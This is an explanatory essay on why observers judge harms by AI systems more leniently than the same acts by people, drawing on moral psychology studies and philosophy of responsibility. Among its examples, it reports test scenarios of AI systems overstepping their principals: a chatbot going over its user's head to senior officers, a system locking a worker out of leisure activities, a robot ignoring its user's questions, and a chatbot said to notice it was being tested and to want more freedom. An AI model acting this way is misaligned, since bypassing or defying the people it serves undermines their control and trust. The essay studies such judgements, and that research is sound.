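# Harms that observers do not recognise as harms when an AI commits them

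## What does it mean to miss a harm done by an AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now screen job applicants, set work schedules, choose what people read and talk with them for hours, and some of what they do hurts people. Psychologists have found that observers often judge an AI that causes harm more leniently than a person who does the same thing. Other harms go unjudged because nobody sees them happen. To learn how AI systems misbehave, companies and governments depend on paid raters who score a system's answers, testers who probe it for bad behaviour, and users and staff who report incidents. If these people do not recognise a harm, it will be missing from the scores, test results and reports.

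### One worker, two schedulers

In an invented case, Rosa works about 36 hours a week in a parcel warehouse. In March she tells head office that the forklifts have bad brakes. Her shift manager resents the complaint, cuts her to 16 hours a week in April and gives the rest of her hours to other people.

In a second version of the case, a scheduling program replaces the manager. It was trained on years of records in which shifts ran less smoothly around people who filed complaints, so Rosa's complaint lowers her score, and the April rota gives her 16 hours a week.

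Rosa suffers the same harm both times. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not anyone is at fault, so a flood that closed the warehouse would harm her too. A wrong is an act that breaks a moral norm. The manager's cut is a wrong because an employer should not punish people for reporting danger. Blame means holding a particular party responsible for a wrong. That party could be the manager, the program, the company that sold the program or the company that switched it on.

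A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), makes a related distinction using the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the deaths, but nobody condemns her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, it is also appropriate to punish her. The chapter adds the responsibility that comes with a role, such as a scientist's duty to check the glass for cracks. An employer that lets a program set people's hours has such duties too.

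An observer is anyone who judges the AI's conduct, such as Rosa, her colleagues, a tester or a regulator. Observers can miss what the program did in four ways. The act goes *unnoticed* when the observer does not see that it took place, as when Rosa reads the rota and assumes that trade is slow. A colleague *excuses* the act when they hear about the score and see nothing wrong with it because the program only fills slots. The personnel office *reclassifies* the act when it accepts that something went wrong but logs it as a software fault. A union official leaves the program *unblamed* when they call the cut retaliation but add that nobody can hold a program responsible.

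All of this can happen with the human manager too. Managers who retaliate seldom announce it, and Rosa might blame slow trade in either version. We therefore learn little about machines from evidence that people overlook a harm by an AI, unless the study includes a human comparison, meaning a condition in which a person commits the same act.

### Six kinds of violation

In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) wrote pairs of one-line scenes that differed as little as possible except in whether the actor was human or artificial. They asked online participants how wrong the behaviour was, how much they blamed the actor and which kind of norm the behaviour broke, if any. The separate questions are useful because an observer can find an act wrong and still blame nobody.

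The design cannot detect every way of missing a harm. Each scene opens by telling participants what they see, so no participant can fail to notice the act. A participant who thinks the machine merely malfunctioned has no obvious answer except the one for "not morally wrong", which groups that person with someone who saw nothing amiss.

The kinds of norm come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that traces moral judgements across cultures to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. It describes people's moral reactions and doesn't establish what is actually wrong. Each concern has its own violation, and the examples below of machines committing these violations come from Maninger and Shank's scenes.

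| Violation | Concern it offends | A machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Care | A dog-training robot jabs a dog to get tricks out of it |
| Unfairness | Fairness | A robot referee makes bad calls in favour of one team |
| Betrayal | Loyalty | A robot mascot boos its own school's team |
| Subversion | Authority | A robot turns away while its user questions its work |
| Degradation | Sanctity | A morgue robot charges its spare battery on top of a corpse |
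| Oppression | Liberty | An automated personnel system bans bright colours at work |

In this list, "harm" means cruelty, injury and neglect, a narrower sense than the setback to Rosa's interests. In the theory, "oppression" means subordination, the unfair control of one party by another.

When the manager cuts Rosa's hours, oppression seems the natural word, since a boss is using power to keep a worker quiet. Maninger and Shank define oppression as dominating and bullying others in personal dealings, and they place discrimination by algorithms under unfairness or harm. By their definition, an observer who calls the cut oppression when the manager makes it and unfairness when the program makes it has applied the theory correctly. So a change of label is weak evidence that the observer has missed something, and a change from "wrong" to "not wrong" is better evidence.

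Maninger and Shank sort the six violations into two groups. Harm, unfairness and degradation are agent-neutral, meaning that the outcome makes them wrong, whoever causes it. Betrayal, subversion and oppression are agent-relative, meaning that they break a bond or duty the particular actor has. Booing a school, for example, is a betrayal when its mascot does it but not when a passing stranger does. Machines have few such bonds, and owners who want a computer to serve them rely on passwords and firewalls where they would expect loyalty from a person. Maninger and Shank therefore expected judgements of machines and humans to differ most on the agent-relative violations, and they tested this in experiments. The grouping is a bit rough. Cheating at a game, for example, counts as unfairness but looks a lot like breaking an agreement with the other players.

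Rosa's case includes both kinds of harm. Her lost pay is bad whoever caused it. The retaliation is bad because a manager owes something to the staff, so without a manager that harm seems to disappear, unless the duty passes to somebody else.

Retaliation also requires a motive, and to judge whether an AI has one, observers rely on mind perception, the degree to which people credit something with a mind. Psychologists divide it into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had people rate the AI systems they use in daily life on both dimensions, and 66% gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feeling. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded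 that people still grant machines an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. An observer who only half believes that the scheduler has a mind may well be unsure whether it retaliated.

### Perhaps there was no wrong to miss

One could object to the whole subject on the grounds that a program can no more do wrong than a hailstorm can. If so, the colleague who looked at Rosa's score and saw no wrong in what the program did was right, and researchers who record such answers as leniency are mislabelling correct judgements.

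Most philosophers would accept the premise, or something close to it, for today's systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the standard view is that AI systems have no moral status of any kind, though that view has come under pressure. The entry distinguishes a thin sense of "agent", roughly a thing that does something, from the thick sense required for praise and blame. A scheduler is an agent only in the thin sense, since a thick agent knows about the world, can act in it, can act on reasons and can be affected by suffering or joy.

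*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues that algorithms are not moral agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a human does but feels nothing, and Véliz thinks of algorithms as partial zombies. A moral agent must be able to govern itself by reasons and answer to others for what it does. Affecting people's lives is not enough, because hurricanes do that too. Véliz imagines a robot that carries someone's heavy groceries. It does so because it was instructed to, and the person's aching arms are no reason for it, since it has no desires and no idea what an aching arm is like. Véliz argues that algorithms meet neither requirement because they feel nothing. An entity that has never felt anything cannot understand what it means to hurt someone, so nothing matters to it, and it cannot act for moral reasons.

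Others reach a similar conclusion without relying on feeling. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within objectives set by someone else. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that any system built to optimise a target has no standing under moral norms, so it cannot bear any of the responsibility.

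The main dissent concerns what machines could become. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) defines a moral agent as something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This seems to require four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being could have each of them without any inner experience. Semler sees no good reason to refuse to hold such a being responsible if it hurts someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim. Semler puts the burden of proof on those who disagree, but admits that no such being exists and that real artificial moral agents are a long way off.

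Part of Véliz's case is out of date. Chatbots now change course when a user argues with them in plain English, whereas Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Véliz could reply that the argument works on the chatbot as one more instruction, and this is the real point of dispute with Semler. Rosa's scheduler is an easier case because it has no moral concepts on any account. The objection therefore holds for it, and the program did no wrong.

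### What the objection leaves standing

Rosa has still lost more than half her hours. Véliz's hurricane is a useful comparison, because people count the damage from a hurricane without accusing it of anything. An observer who infers from "the program did no wrong" that "nothing bad happened" has confused a wrong with a harm.

Véliz argues just as firmly that people are responsible for what a program does. Someone wronged by an algorithm, she says, would seek redress from the people who designed it, deployed it and should have supervised it, and would not think of punishing the algorithm itself.

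It is unclear whether any of those people did wrong. Nobody in Rosa's warehouse wrote a rule against complainers; the program picked up the pattern from old records. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people who can no longer predict what a learning machine will do cannot fairly be held responsible for it. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible. If Matthias is right, the observer who sees no wrong anywhere in Rosa's case is right about the people too.

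*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives what seems to me the wrong place to look for certainty but a good reply.

On the classical view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, could weigh the options and decide, and knew or should have known the relevant facts. Those who believe in a responsibility gap add that the person must also have control once things are in motion. The chapter rejects this extra condition using the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position, because the commander can foresee the kinds of accident that can follow, even if not the particular accident. The chapter does not try to show that somebody is always responsible.

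The analogy is weaker for the warehouse, because a company that buys scheduling software may have little idea what the software has learned, whereas a driver with epilepsy knows the danger well. By the chapter's reasoning, finding out is part of the buyer's role. That seems fair for Rosa's employer, who could have asked whether the program reads complaints. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the result.

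It also warns against confusing a responsibility gap with a case where the responsible people are hard to identify. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, the causes ranged from doors left open to faults in the ship's design. Many people shared the responsibility, and it was difficult to work out how much each of them bore. AI products also involve many people, and an observer who cannot identify who is responsible for a harm may conclude too quickly that nobody is.

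One class of harms may be wrong regardless of anyone's state of mind. *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* (Reinhardt, 2024) takes up the philosopher Deborah Hellman's view that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, and that the social context determines whether it does. Hellman uses an example from Nelson Mandela's memoirs. South African prisons under apartheid issued shorts to black prisoners and long trousers to others. Shorts suited the climate, but they marked grown men as boys. On this account, the policy demeaned the prisoners whether or not they felt demeaned or the guards meant to demean them. Reinhardt extends the account to algorithms, which can draw demeaning distinctions that no developer intended, and whose targets often do not know that a system has sorted them.

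If Hellman is right, an observer who sees no wrong can be mistaken even when the machine is not a moral agent and the victim has no complaint. But other philosophers dispute the account, and Reinhardt leaves open who holds the duty of respect, including whether it can pass to a technology and whether bystanders have a duty to respond. We can therefore use the account to conclude that a wrong occurred without being able to identify who is to blame.

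### The danger of blaming the machine

Some observers make the opposite mistake and hold the machine responsible. Véliz fears that this lets the people who made and ran it escape blame, which encourages them to be reckless.

Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to that fear. Their 199 American participants played jurors in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 36% had given the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Once the AI was excluded, this participant raised the victim's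 share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or user picked up some fault that would have gone to the deployer if the deployer had inherited the AI's whole share. Much of this is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the others raises every remaining party's percentage. The safer figure is 27%, which is measured against proportional scaling. The experiment also had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether jurors would shift fault in the same way if an employee, say, were removed from the list.

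*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that it can still be useful to hold an AI agent accountable, or an entity tied to it such as its owner, because an autonomous agent may have no traceable human operator. This proposal is practical, and one could accept it while agreeing with Véliz that a program cannot deserve punishment. It is of little help in Rosa's case because her employer is easy to find.

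Even if the scheduler did no wrong, Rosa's failure to notice is an error, because she has a false belief about why her hours fell. She might have held the same belief about a manager who kept quiet. The colleague who excuses the program is then right about the program, and is wrong only in concluding that Rosa was not harmed or that no person was at fault. The union official is likewise right not to blame the program, but is mistaken to stop there if somebody knew, or should have known, what it might learn. Reclassifying the harm as a malfunction is harder to judge. The word would be fair if the scheduler had dropped Rosa because of a corrupted file, but this one did what its training led it to do, and a technician who opens the fault ticket may not find a bug.

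## Which kinds of AI misconduct are most often judged not wrong?

Psychologists have shown people short descriptions of misconduct to measure how often they excuse a machine's act or put it in a different category. The clearest case of excusing is subversion, in which an AI defies or bypasses someone with authority over it. In the main experiments, about 40% of participants saw nothing wrong when a machine did this, compared with just under 20% when a person did. The gap is smaller for other kinds of misconduct, and for some there may be none.

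The difference between how often people excuse a machine and how often they excuse a person matters more than the rate for machines alone. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants excused a machine's betrayal and 17% excused a person's, so most of that leniency had nothing to do with the betrayer being a machine.

### Rewriting human misconduct for machines

Maninger and Shank started from a set of one-line scenes of human wrongdoing that a team led by Scott Clifford published in 2015. Clifford's team wrote 132 scenes and kept 90. It kept a scene only if at least 60% of raters chose the violation it was meant to show and no more than 20% chose any other single violation.

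Maninger and Shank replaced the human in some of these scenes with a robot, a program or a device. In one, a weight-loss kiosk that comments out loud on how fat a customer looks replaced a woman who says this about another woman in her jeans. They could not adapt other scenes, such as one where a boy laughs at his brother for getting dumped, because an AI has no brother or childhood. After a pilot with 19 people, they chose 18 scenes, three for each violation.

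In Study 1, 135 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each rated six machine scenes, one per violation. Maninger and Shank compared these ratings with those that Clifford's team had collected for the original human scenes several years earlier. The comparison is weak because the wording and the participants changed as well as the actor. The human scenes had also been filtered to keep only clear violations, while the machine scenes had not.

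Study 2 fixed most of this. Maninger and Shank rewrote the machine scenes with people in place of the machines and kept the new details, so one scene now had a worker at a weight-loss kiosk insulting the customer. They then randomly assigned 281 new participants to see either the human or the machine versions.

In Study 1, participants picked the expected violation 73.6% of the time for people and 46.1% of the time for machines. In Study 2, after the repair, the figures were 60.7% and 50.0%. The gap shrank by more than half, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the rewriting.

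| Violation | "Not wrong" in Study 1: machine | "Not wrong" in Study 1: person | Expected label in Study 2: machine | Expected label in Study 2: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 43.3% | 19.8% | 20.7% | 56.4% |
| Oppression | 23.3% | 11.2% | 34.4% | 52.7% |
| Harm | 10.4% | 0.8% | 64.7% | 69.0% |
| Betrayal | 23.0% | 17.1% | 44.1% | 49.0% |
| Degradation | 20.7% | 16.4% | 42.6% | 50.3% |
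| Unfairness | 5.9% | 2.4% | 71.4% | 76.6% |

In Study 1, the gaps for subversion and harm are statistically significant, and the gap for oppression is borderline. In Study 2, only the gaps for subversion and oppression are significant. Maninger and Shank had expected the actor to matter most for the three agent-relative violations (subversion, oppression and betrayal), but the results for betrayal did not match that expectation.

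### Subversion and oppression

Participants in Study 2 could label an act as the expected violation, as a different violation, or as not morally wrong. For subversion, "not wrong" answers rose from 18.1% when a person committed it to 39.1% when a machine did, and answers naming a different violation rose from 25.5% to 40.2%.

Participants judged oppression "not wrong" about as often for machines (34.4%) as for people (32.3%). They were more likely to classify the act as a different violation when a machine committed it (31.1%) than when a person did (about 15%). (Maninger and Shank print 12.1% for people, apparently a misprint, since the shares should add up to 100% and their test statistic fits 15.1%.) Participants who chose a different violation still judged the act wrong, so they largely recognised the harm.

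The evidence that people excuse machines for subversion but not for oppression is weaker than it looks, because each category ended up with only two scenes. Maninger and Shank dropped a subversion scene, in which a smart-home device keeps interrupting someone's story, because participants saw no violation when a person did the interrupting. They moved an oppression scene to the unfairness category because its machine version, a voting booth that favours one party, no longer involved anyone controlling anyone else.

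They kept a scene about a dress code, though, in which a human resources (HR) coordinator bans bright colours at work. In Clifford's original, a pastor banned them in church, and raters mostly found that oppressive. When the HR coordinator did it, 57.4% of participants saw nothing wrong. The percentages imply that this scene produced about 27 of the 30 "not wrong" answers about human oppressors. The other scene, in which an adviser forces a girl to enrol as a pre-medical student, produced about three. The human rate of 32.3% therefore mostly reflects what people think about dress codes. Without that scene, it would have been around 7%, and the machine's rate might have fallen by a similar amount or hardly at all.

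Study 2 also had only about 90 answers on each side, so it could have missed a true gap of up to roughly 16 points for oppression. Study 1 had found a 12-point gap. Study 2 is therefore good evidence that people relabel a machine's oppression, but only weak evidence that they don't excuse it.

The subversion result is firmer, since a gap of more than 20 points appeared in both studies, but the scenes changed the relationship as well as the actor. In the machine versions, a robot turns its back and moves away while its user questions its work, and a smart-home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service. In the human versions, an employee does these things to a boss. Some participants may therefore have excused the machine because they saw no authority for it to defy. Others may have assumed that the smart-home system misheard a command.

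Both acts are merely rude. Someone who doesn't mind a loud television may react quite differently to an AI agent that ignores an order to stop.

### Wrongness and blame

Besides choosing a label, participants rated each act from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). In Study 2 the average was 3.41 for machines and 3.56 for people, a real but small difference. Ratings differed more by the participant's gender, averaging 3.58 among women and 3.35 among men.

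Participants in both studies rated harm and subversion as less wrong when a machine was responsible. Participants in Study 1 also rated betrayal this way, but the difference disappeared in Study 2 once the scenes matched. Ratings of unfairness did not differ reliably in either study.

Average blame on a five-point scale was 2.34 for machines and 3.88 for people, a gap ten times as large as the one for wrongness. The typical participant therefore resembled the union official in Rosa's warehouse more than the colleague who saw nothing amiss. They thought the act was wrong but did not hold the machine responsible for it. They also thought machines were less able than people to change the outcome, and they called 44.2% of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 81.7% of the people's.

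Maninger and Shank then compared blame while holding constant how able, intentional, justified, responsible and wrong the actor seemed, and most of the gap disappeared. Machines received somewhat more blame than people for unfairness and less for betrayal. Blame for harm did not differ reliably, and Maninger and Shank concluded that a machine that directly hurts someone receives about the same blame as a person would. That conclusion is too strong, because the adjusted figures compare a machine with a person whom participants consider equally capable and deliberate, and participants rarely saw them as equal in these respects.

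### Misconduct that people had really met

In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) used encounters that participants in earlier research had reported, in which an AI did something morally wrong. This avoided asking people to judge odd scenarios, such as a robot mascot booing its own school. They also wrote nearly identical versions with a human in the AI's place.

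Across these scenarios, participants judged the humans more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AIs. A second study gave the same result. However, Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, cites the paper for the opposite claim, that people generally blame AI more than humans for similar behaviour. Banks attributes the greater blame to people's denial that AI has agency, but that denial would more plausibly lead people to blame AI less.

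In the second study, Wilson and colleagues also showed some participants the contrasting version, so that a person rating the AI could see a human doing the same thing. Seeing both versions made no significant difference. This suggests that participants believed the two cases differ, since the comparison would probably have reduced the leniency if it were an oversight. Their written comments fit this. They often described the AI as programmed and therefore as not having meant any harm, while they treated humans either as fully responsible or as having made an honest mistake.

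Wilson and colleagues still found that people generally regard a wrong as a wrong when an AI commits it. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, had similarly reported that after a violation, people saw more wrong in the AI, but not in the organisation, the programmer or the users. This gives some reason to doubt that observers who notice an AI's misconduct will go on to look for the people behind it.

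These studies add to the evidence that observers are generally more lenient towards AI, but they are less useful for comparing kinds of misconduct.

### The closest thing to a replication

In *Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics*, He, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked 40 students at Shenzhen University in China to judge acts of betrayal and subversion. They translated and adapted scenes from Clifford's bank, which Maninger and Shank had also used. Every student judged both humans and AIs, so differences between the two sets of judgements can't be explained by different people having rated each.

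The students rated each act from 1 ("totally immoral") to 5 ("totally moral"). Betrayal averaged 1.50 when a human committed it and 1.64 when an AI did. Subversion averaged 1.68 for humans and 1.78 for AIs, but the printed averages are slightly inconsistent, and this gap may be nearer 0.2. For neutral acts, such as wearing a heavy coat in summer, it made no difference whether the actor was a human or an AI.

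He and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, looking at the N1, an early response that they take as a sign of a person's first moral intuition. For both betrayal and subversion, the N1 was about a quarter smaller when the actor was an AI. On that reading, the leniency begins before any deliberate reasoning. But the N1 is also a general marker of early, automatic processing, and the students knew from the start of each block whether they would be reading about humans or AIs, so they may have paid less attention to the AI blocks.

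The experiment supports Maninger and Shank's finding on subversion and also shows a betrayal gap, which their Study 2 did not find. The average student still considered all of these acts close to totally immoral, so the results do not show people excusing them. He and colleagues did not test the other four violations, so the experiment cannot show whether betrayal and subversion differ from the rest.

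### A conflict over harm

*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, reports the largest body of evidence on this question. In its experiments, 5,904 people in the United States read about either a machine or a human doing the same thing. They judged machines more harshly than humans when the scenario involved physical harm. They were more lenient towards machines when it involved unfairness, mostly because they saw less intention in what a machine did.

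Maninger and Shank had found nearly the reverse, with more leniency towards machines for harm and no reliable difference for unfairness. The two results on harm may be compatible. Two of Maninger and Shank's three harm scenes are insults (the kiosk's remark about the jeans and an image website's comparison of a woman to an overweight bulldog), and in the third a robot jabs a dog. No person is physically injured in any of them. People could well forgive a machine for an insult, which seems to require malice, and still be harsh when a machine injures somebody.

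The conflict over unfairness is harder to resolve. Hidalgo's sample is far larger, but Maninger and Shank's unfairness scenes included a bribe, a judge with a conflict of interest and a crooked referee. Very few participants excused any actor for such blatant acts, so greater leniency toward one actor than another would be hard to detect.

### Seven conversations with a chatbot

Maninger and Shank submitted their paper in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and their participants had to picture kiosks and robots. Banks interviewed 28 people with a range of jobs, educational backgrounds and political views over Zoom. She showed them screenshots of seven mock exchanges, which looked like a ChatGPT conversation and were written partly with ChatGPT. For each one, Banks asked whether the AI's behaviour was good or bad, moral or immoral, and why.

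| Violation | What the chatbot did | Participants who called it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Urged chaos and contradiction on a user who wanted help structuring a paper | 25 (89%) |
| Oppression | Locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours so that they would meet a deadline | 21 (75%) |
| Unfairness | Won three coin flips in a row that it ran itself | 20 (71%) |
| Subversion | Went over its user's head to senior military officers | 20 (71%) |
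| Harm | Belittled a user who had asked for a confidence boost | 16 (57%) |
| Dishonesty | Recommended holiday attractions that do not exist | 15 (54%) |
| Betrayal | Revealed that it was using the user's chats to improve itself and raise profits | 6 (21%) |

The percentages measure the share of participants who called the behaviour bad, whether because it was immoral or because the product was useless. They therefore can't be compared directly with Maninger and Shank's ranking, which they seem to reverse, with degradation at the top and subversion well recognised. The degradation exchange is mostly useless, consisting of terrible advice about an essay, and 19 of the 28 participants complained that the chatbot had not done its job.

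The same complaint, which Banks calls non-performance, came up in every exchange except the betrayal. When the chatbot belittled its user, ten participants objected that it had not delivered what the user asked for. Eight of those ten also objected that the chatbot had hurt the person, so most of them were not treating cruelty only as poor service. The interview let them mention both problems, whereas a form that allowed only one answer might have recorded only the poor service.

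Participants were much more likely to judge subversion wrong here than in Maninger and Shank's experiments. That may be because bypassing a commander is more serious than turning up a television, or because people have become used to software that acts on its own. These data don't distinguish between the two explanations. Some participants with mixed feelings thought the chatbot was probably right to put safety first, even if it broke protocol.

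Seven participants also had mixed feelings about the oppression exchange, and most of them wanted to know whether the user or a manager had asked for the restrictions. Rosa's employer chose to switch on its scheduler, so these participants might well hesitate over her case too.

Betrayal stands out. Fifteen participants gave a mixed verdict, six called the behaviour bad and six called it good. Some weighed the lack of consent against the benefits of a better product, and five suggested that the user should have known. None mentioned disloyalty. Banks asks whether people feel that an AI cannot betray them at all. It is also possible that the participants were already used to companies collecting their data and would have been just as unconcerned if a human employee had explained the policy.

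Settling this would require a comparison with humans, which Banks did not include. The comparison would also help in interpreting the complaints about non-performance, because a human assistant who responded to a request for encouragement with insults would also be bad at the job. The sample leaned liberal, and a single analyst interpreted the answers. The interviews are better evidence of how people talk about a chatbot's misconduct than of how often they fail to recognise it.

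Banks's results offer one clue about when people notice bad behaviour by an AI. Banks began with general questions about chatbots and only later asked how chatbots could be bad. Seven of the 28 participants had not named any bad behaviour by the AI before that direct question. Once asked, all but two participants could give an example.

### Ranking the categories

The list below ranks the six violations by the strength of the evidence that observers judge each one less wrong *because* a machine did it. The order of the last three is close to guesswork.

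1. Subversion comes first. Participants excused machines far more often in both of Maninger and Shank's studies, and He and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction. The evidence is mostly about disrespect, and people may be much less forgiving when an AI defies an order that matters.
2. Harm short of serious injury is next. The ratings were lower for machines in both studies, though only about one participant in ten saw nothing wrong. For physical injury, Hidalgo's results suggest that people are harsher on machines.
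3. Betrayal has a mixed record, with a gap in Study 1, none in Study 2 and a small one among the students in Shenzhen. Banks's participants rarely condemned it, but they might have treated a person the same way.
4. For unfairness, Hidalgo's large sample was easier on machines, whereas Maninger and Shank found no reliable difference. Very few of their participants excused it in anyone.
5. Oppression showed a borderline gap in Study 1 and almost none in Study 2. There is better evidence that observers give it another name when a machine is responsible.
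6. Degradation has the least behind it, a borderline difference in the wrongness ratings of Study 2.

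## Why does the same act look less wrong from a machine, and when does it look worse?

Psychologists have four main explanations for the leniency in these experiments. Observers may think that a machine lacks a mind, or that it has no motive to do harm. They may treat it as a tool, so that its misconduct looks like a malfunction. Or they may assume that a clever machine is also a good one. The explanations overlap but lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested some of these by checking whether people judge an AI differently when its description changes. A good explanation must also account for cases where people judge the machine more harshly, such as the physical injuries in Hidalgo's experiments.

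### How people arrive at blame

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe describe blame as the end of a path of questions, which observers usually answer quickly and without being aware of it. In Rosa's case the path looks like this:

1. Did something happen that breaks a norm? An observer has to see that Rosa lost her hours because she complained, and that trade was not simply slow.
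2. Did an agent cause it? If a storm closed the warehouse, the path ends here and nobody gets the blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally? The path splits at this point.
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? A manager who cuts Rosa's hours to keep her quiet deserves more blame than one who cuts them because her doctor advised it.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the harm, and could it have done so? Observers blame an agent for something unintended only if both answers are yes.

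Observers who miss a harm stop at different questions on this path. Rosa, who thinks trade is slow, stops at the first, as does the colleague who sees nothing wrong in a program filling slots. The personnel office that logs a software fault stops at the third, having answered "no".

The path also helps explain why Maninger and Shank found a far wider gap for blame than for wrongness. Observers can often decide that an act breaks a norm without thinking much about who did it. But from the third question onwards they have to think about the actor's mind, where a machine and a person seem most different.

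Malle and his co-authors developed the model for judgements of humans. The experiments below only partly address whether observers follow the same path when the actor is a machine.

### Does the machine seem to have a mind?

The first explanation is that people judge machines leniently because they think machines have little agency or experience. If so, people should see less of a mind in a machine than in a person who does the same job, and they should become less lenient when persuaded that the machine has more of a mind.

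The broadest evidence on the first point comes from Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a review of 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. Participants judged that artificial partners had less agency than human ones (a gap of 0.71 standard deviations, from 11 studies) and less responsibility for what happened (0.51, from 12 studies). By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect and 0.8 is a large one.

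Zhou and colleagues also found a gap of 0.38 in what they call moral engagement, based on eight studies. This measures how morally the participants themselves behaved towards their partner, including how guilty they felt, rather than how they judged the partner's behaviour. Someone who feels free to cheat a chatbot might still object if the chatbot cheated them.

The participants were either dealing with the partner or imagining that they were, so none of these figures describes bystanders. The responsibility figure covers credit for good outcomes as well as blame for bad ones. It came mostly from online studies in which people imagined the interaction, where the gap was 0.63. In the three laboratory studies with real-time interaction, the gap was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Three studies are too few to show that the gap disappears in real encounters, but the difference is a bit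 worrying because nearly all the evidence for leniency comes from people reading short written scenes.

Testing the second point requires an experiment that changes how much of a mind people see in the AI. *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports several such experiments, run in China. The researchers first checked whether people react less strongly to discrimination by an AI. They gave 176 people three cases: the rejection of experienced applicants without prestigious degrees, a round of layoffs that mostly hit workers over 35, and promotions that went almost entirely to men. Some participants read that a human resources manager had made the decisions, and the rest read that an AI had. Participants then answered 15 questions on a seven-point scale, and in all three cases the average response was 0.8 to 0.9 points weaker for the AI.

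On the questions about moral judgement, the AI averaged 4.68 and the manager 5.18. The gap was about twice as large on the questions about emotions (4.24 against 5.32) and taking action (4.00 against 5.15). So participants thought the discrimination was only modestly less wrong when the AI committed it, but whether it was the AI or the manager mattered more to how angry they got and how willing they were to act.

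In the next two experiments, participants read a short text before judging a hiring case in which the first screener consistently scored women lower than men. One text, meant to make the AI seem to have more agency, described how Claude 3, a chatbot made by Anthropic, seemed to notice that engineers were testing it. A second text described AI systems that recognise and even have emotions. Other participants read matching texts about perceptive or sensitive people, or a neutral text about the history of machines or chairs.

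| Text read beforehand | Response to the AI | Response to the human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (history of machines) | 4.79 | 5.60 | 0.81 |
| High agency | 5.30 | 5.51 | 0.21 |
| Neutral (history of chairs) | 4.11 | 5.12 | 1.01 |
| High experience | 4.89 | 5.15 | 0.26 |

About three quarters of the gap disappeared each time, almost entirely because people responded differently to the AI. This strongly supports the first explanation, because Hu and colleagues changed what people believed about the AI's mind and included a human comparison. However, an enthusiastic article about conscious chatbots may have let participants guess what the researchers hoped to find.

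Hu and colleagues' conclusion that agency and experience each matter in their own right is less certain. Their agency text also told participants that Claude 3 seemed to be truly conscious and wanted more freedom, which suggests feelings as well as planning. When 376 other people rated a decision-maker on both dimensions, the two ratings correlated at 0.83, so people who gave a high score for one usually gave a high score for the other. The estimated contribution of each was barely distinguishable from zero (the lower limits were 0.03 for agency and 0.003 for experience, on a standardised scale). These data support the claim that people respond more strongly to an AI that seems to have more of a mind, but they don't show whether agency, experience or both produce the effect.

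### Making an AI seem more human

Hu and colleagues then ran an experiment to try to strengthen people's responses. All 213 participants read one of four introductions and then judged the AI that had marked women down. The control group read a dry history of AI technology. A second group read a first-person greeting from a driving assistant called Luyao, who talked about "my brain" and "my mission". A third group read that AI is objective, fair and easy to check, which was meant to raise their expectations. The fourth group read both the greeting and the praise.

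The control group's average response was 3.55 out of 7. It was 5.07 after the greeting, 4.85 after the praise and 5.64 after both. These are big differences for a few paragraphs of text, but we can't tell whether the intervention closed the gap with humans, because no group judged a human manager. The control score is also suspiciously low. Participants in the two earlier experiments had given an AI 4.79 and 4.11 for the same offence after reading about machines and chairs. The history of AI may have made the recruiter seem more like a mere product, in which case part of the improvement is due to an unusually low control score.

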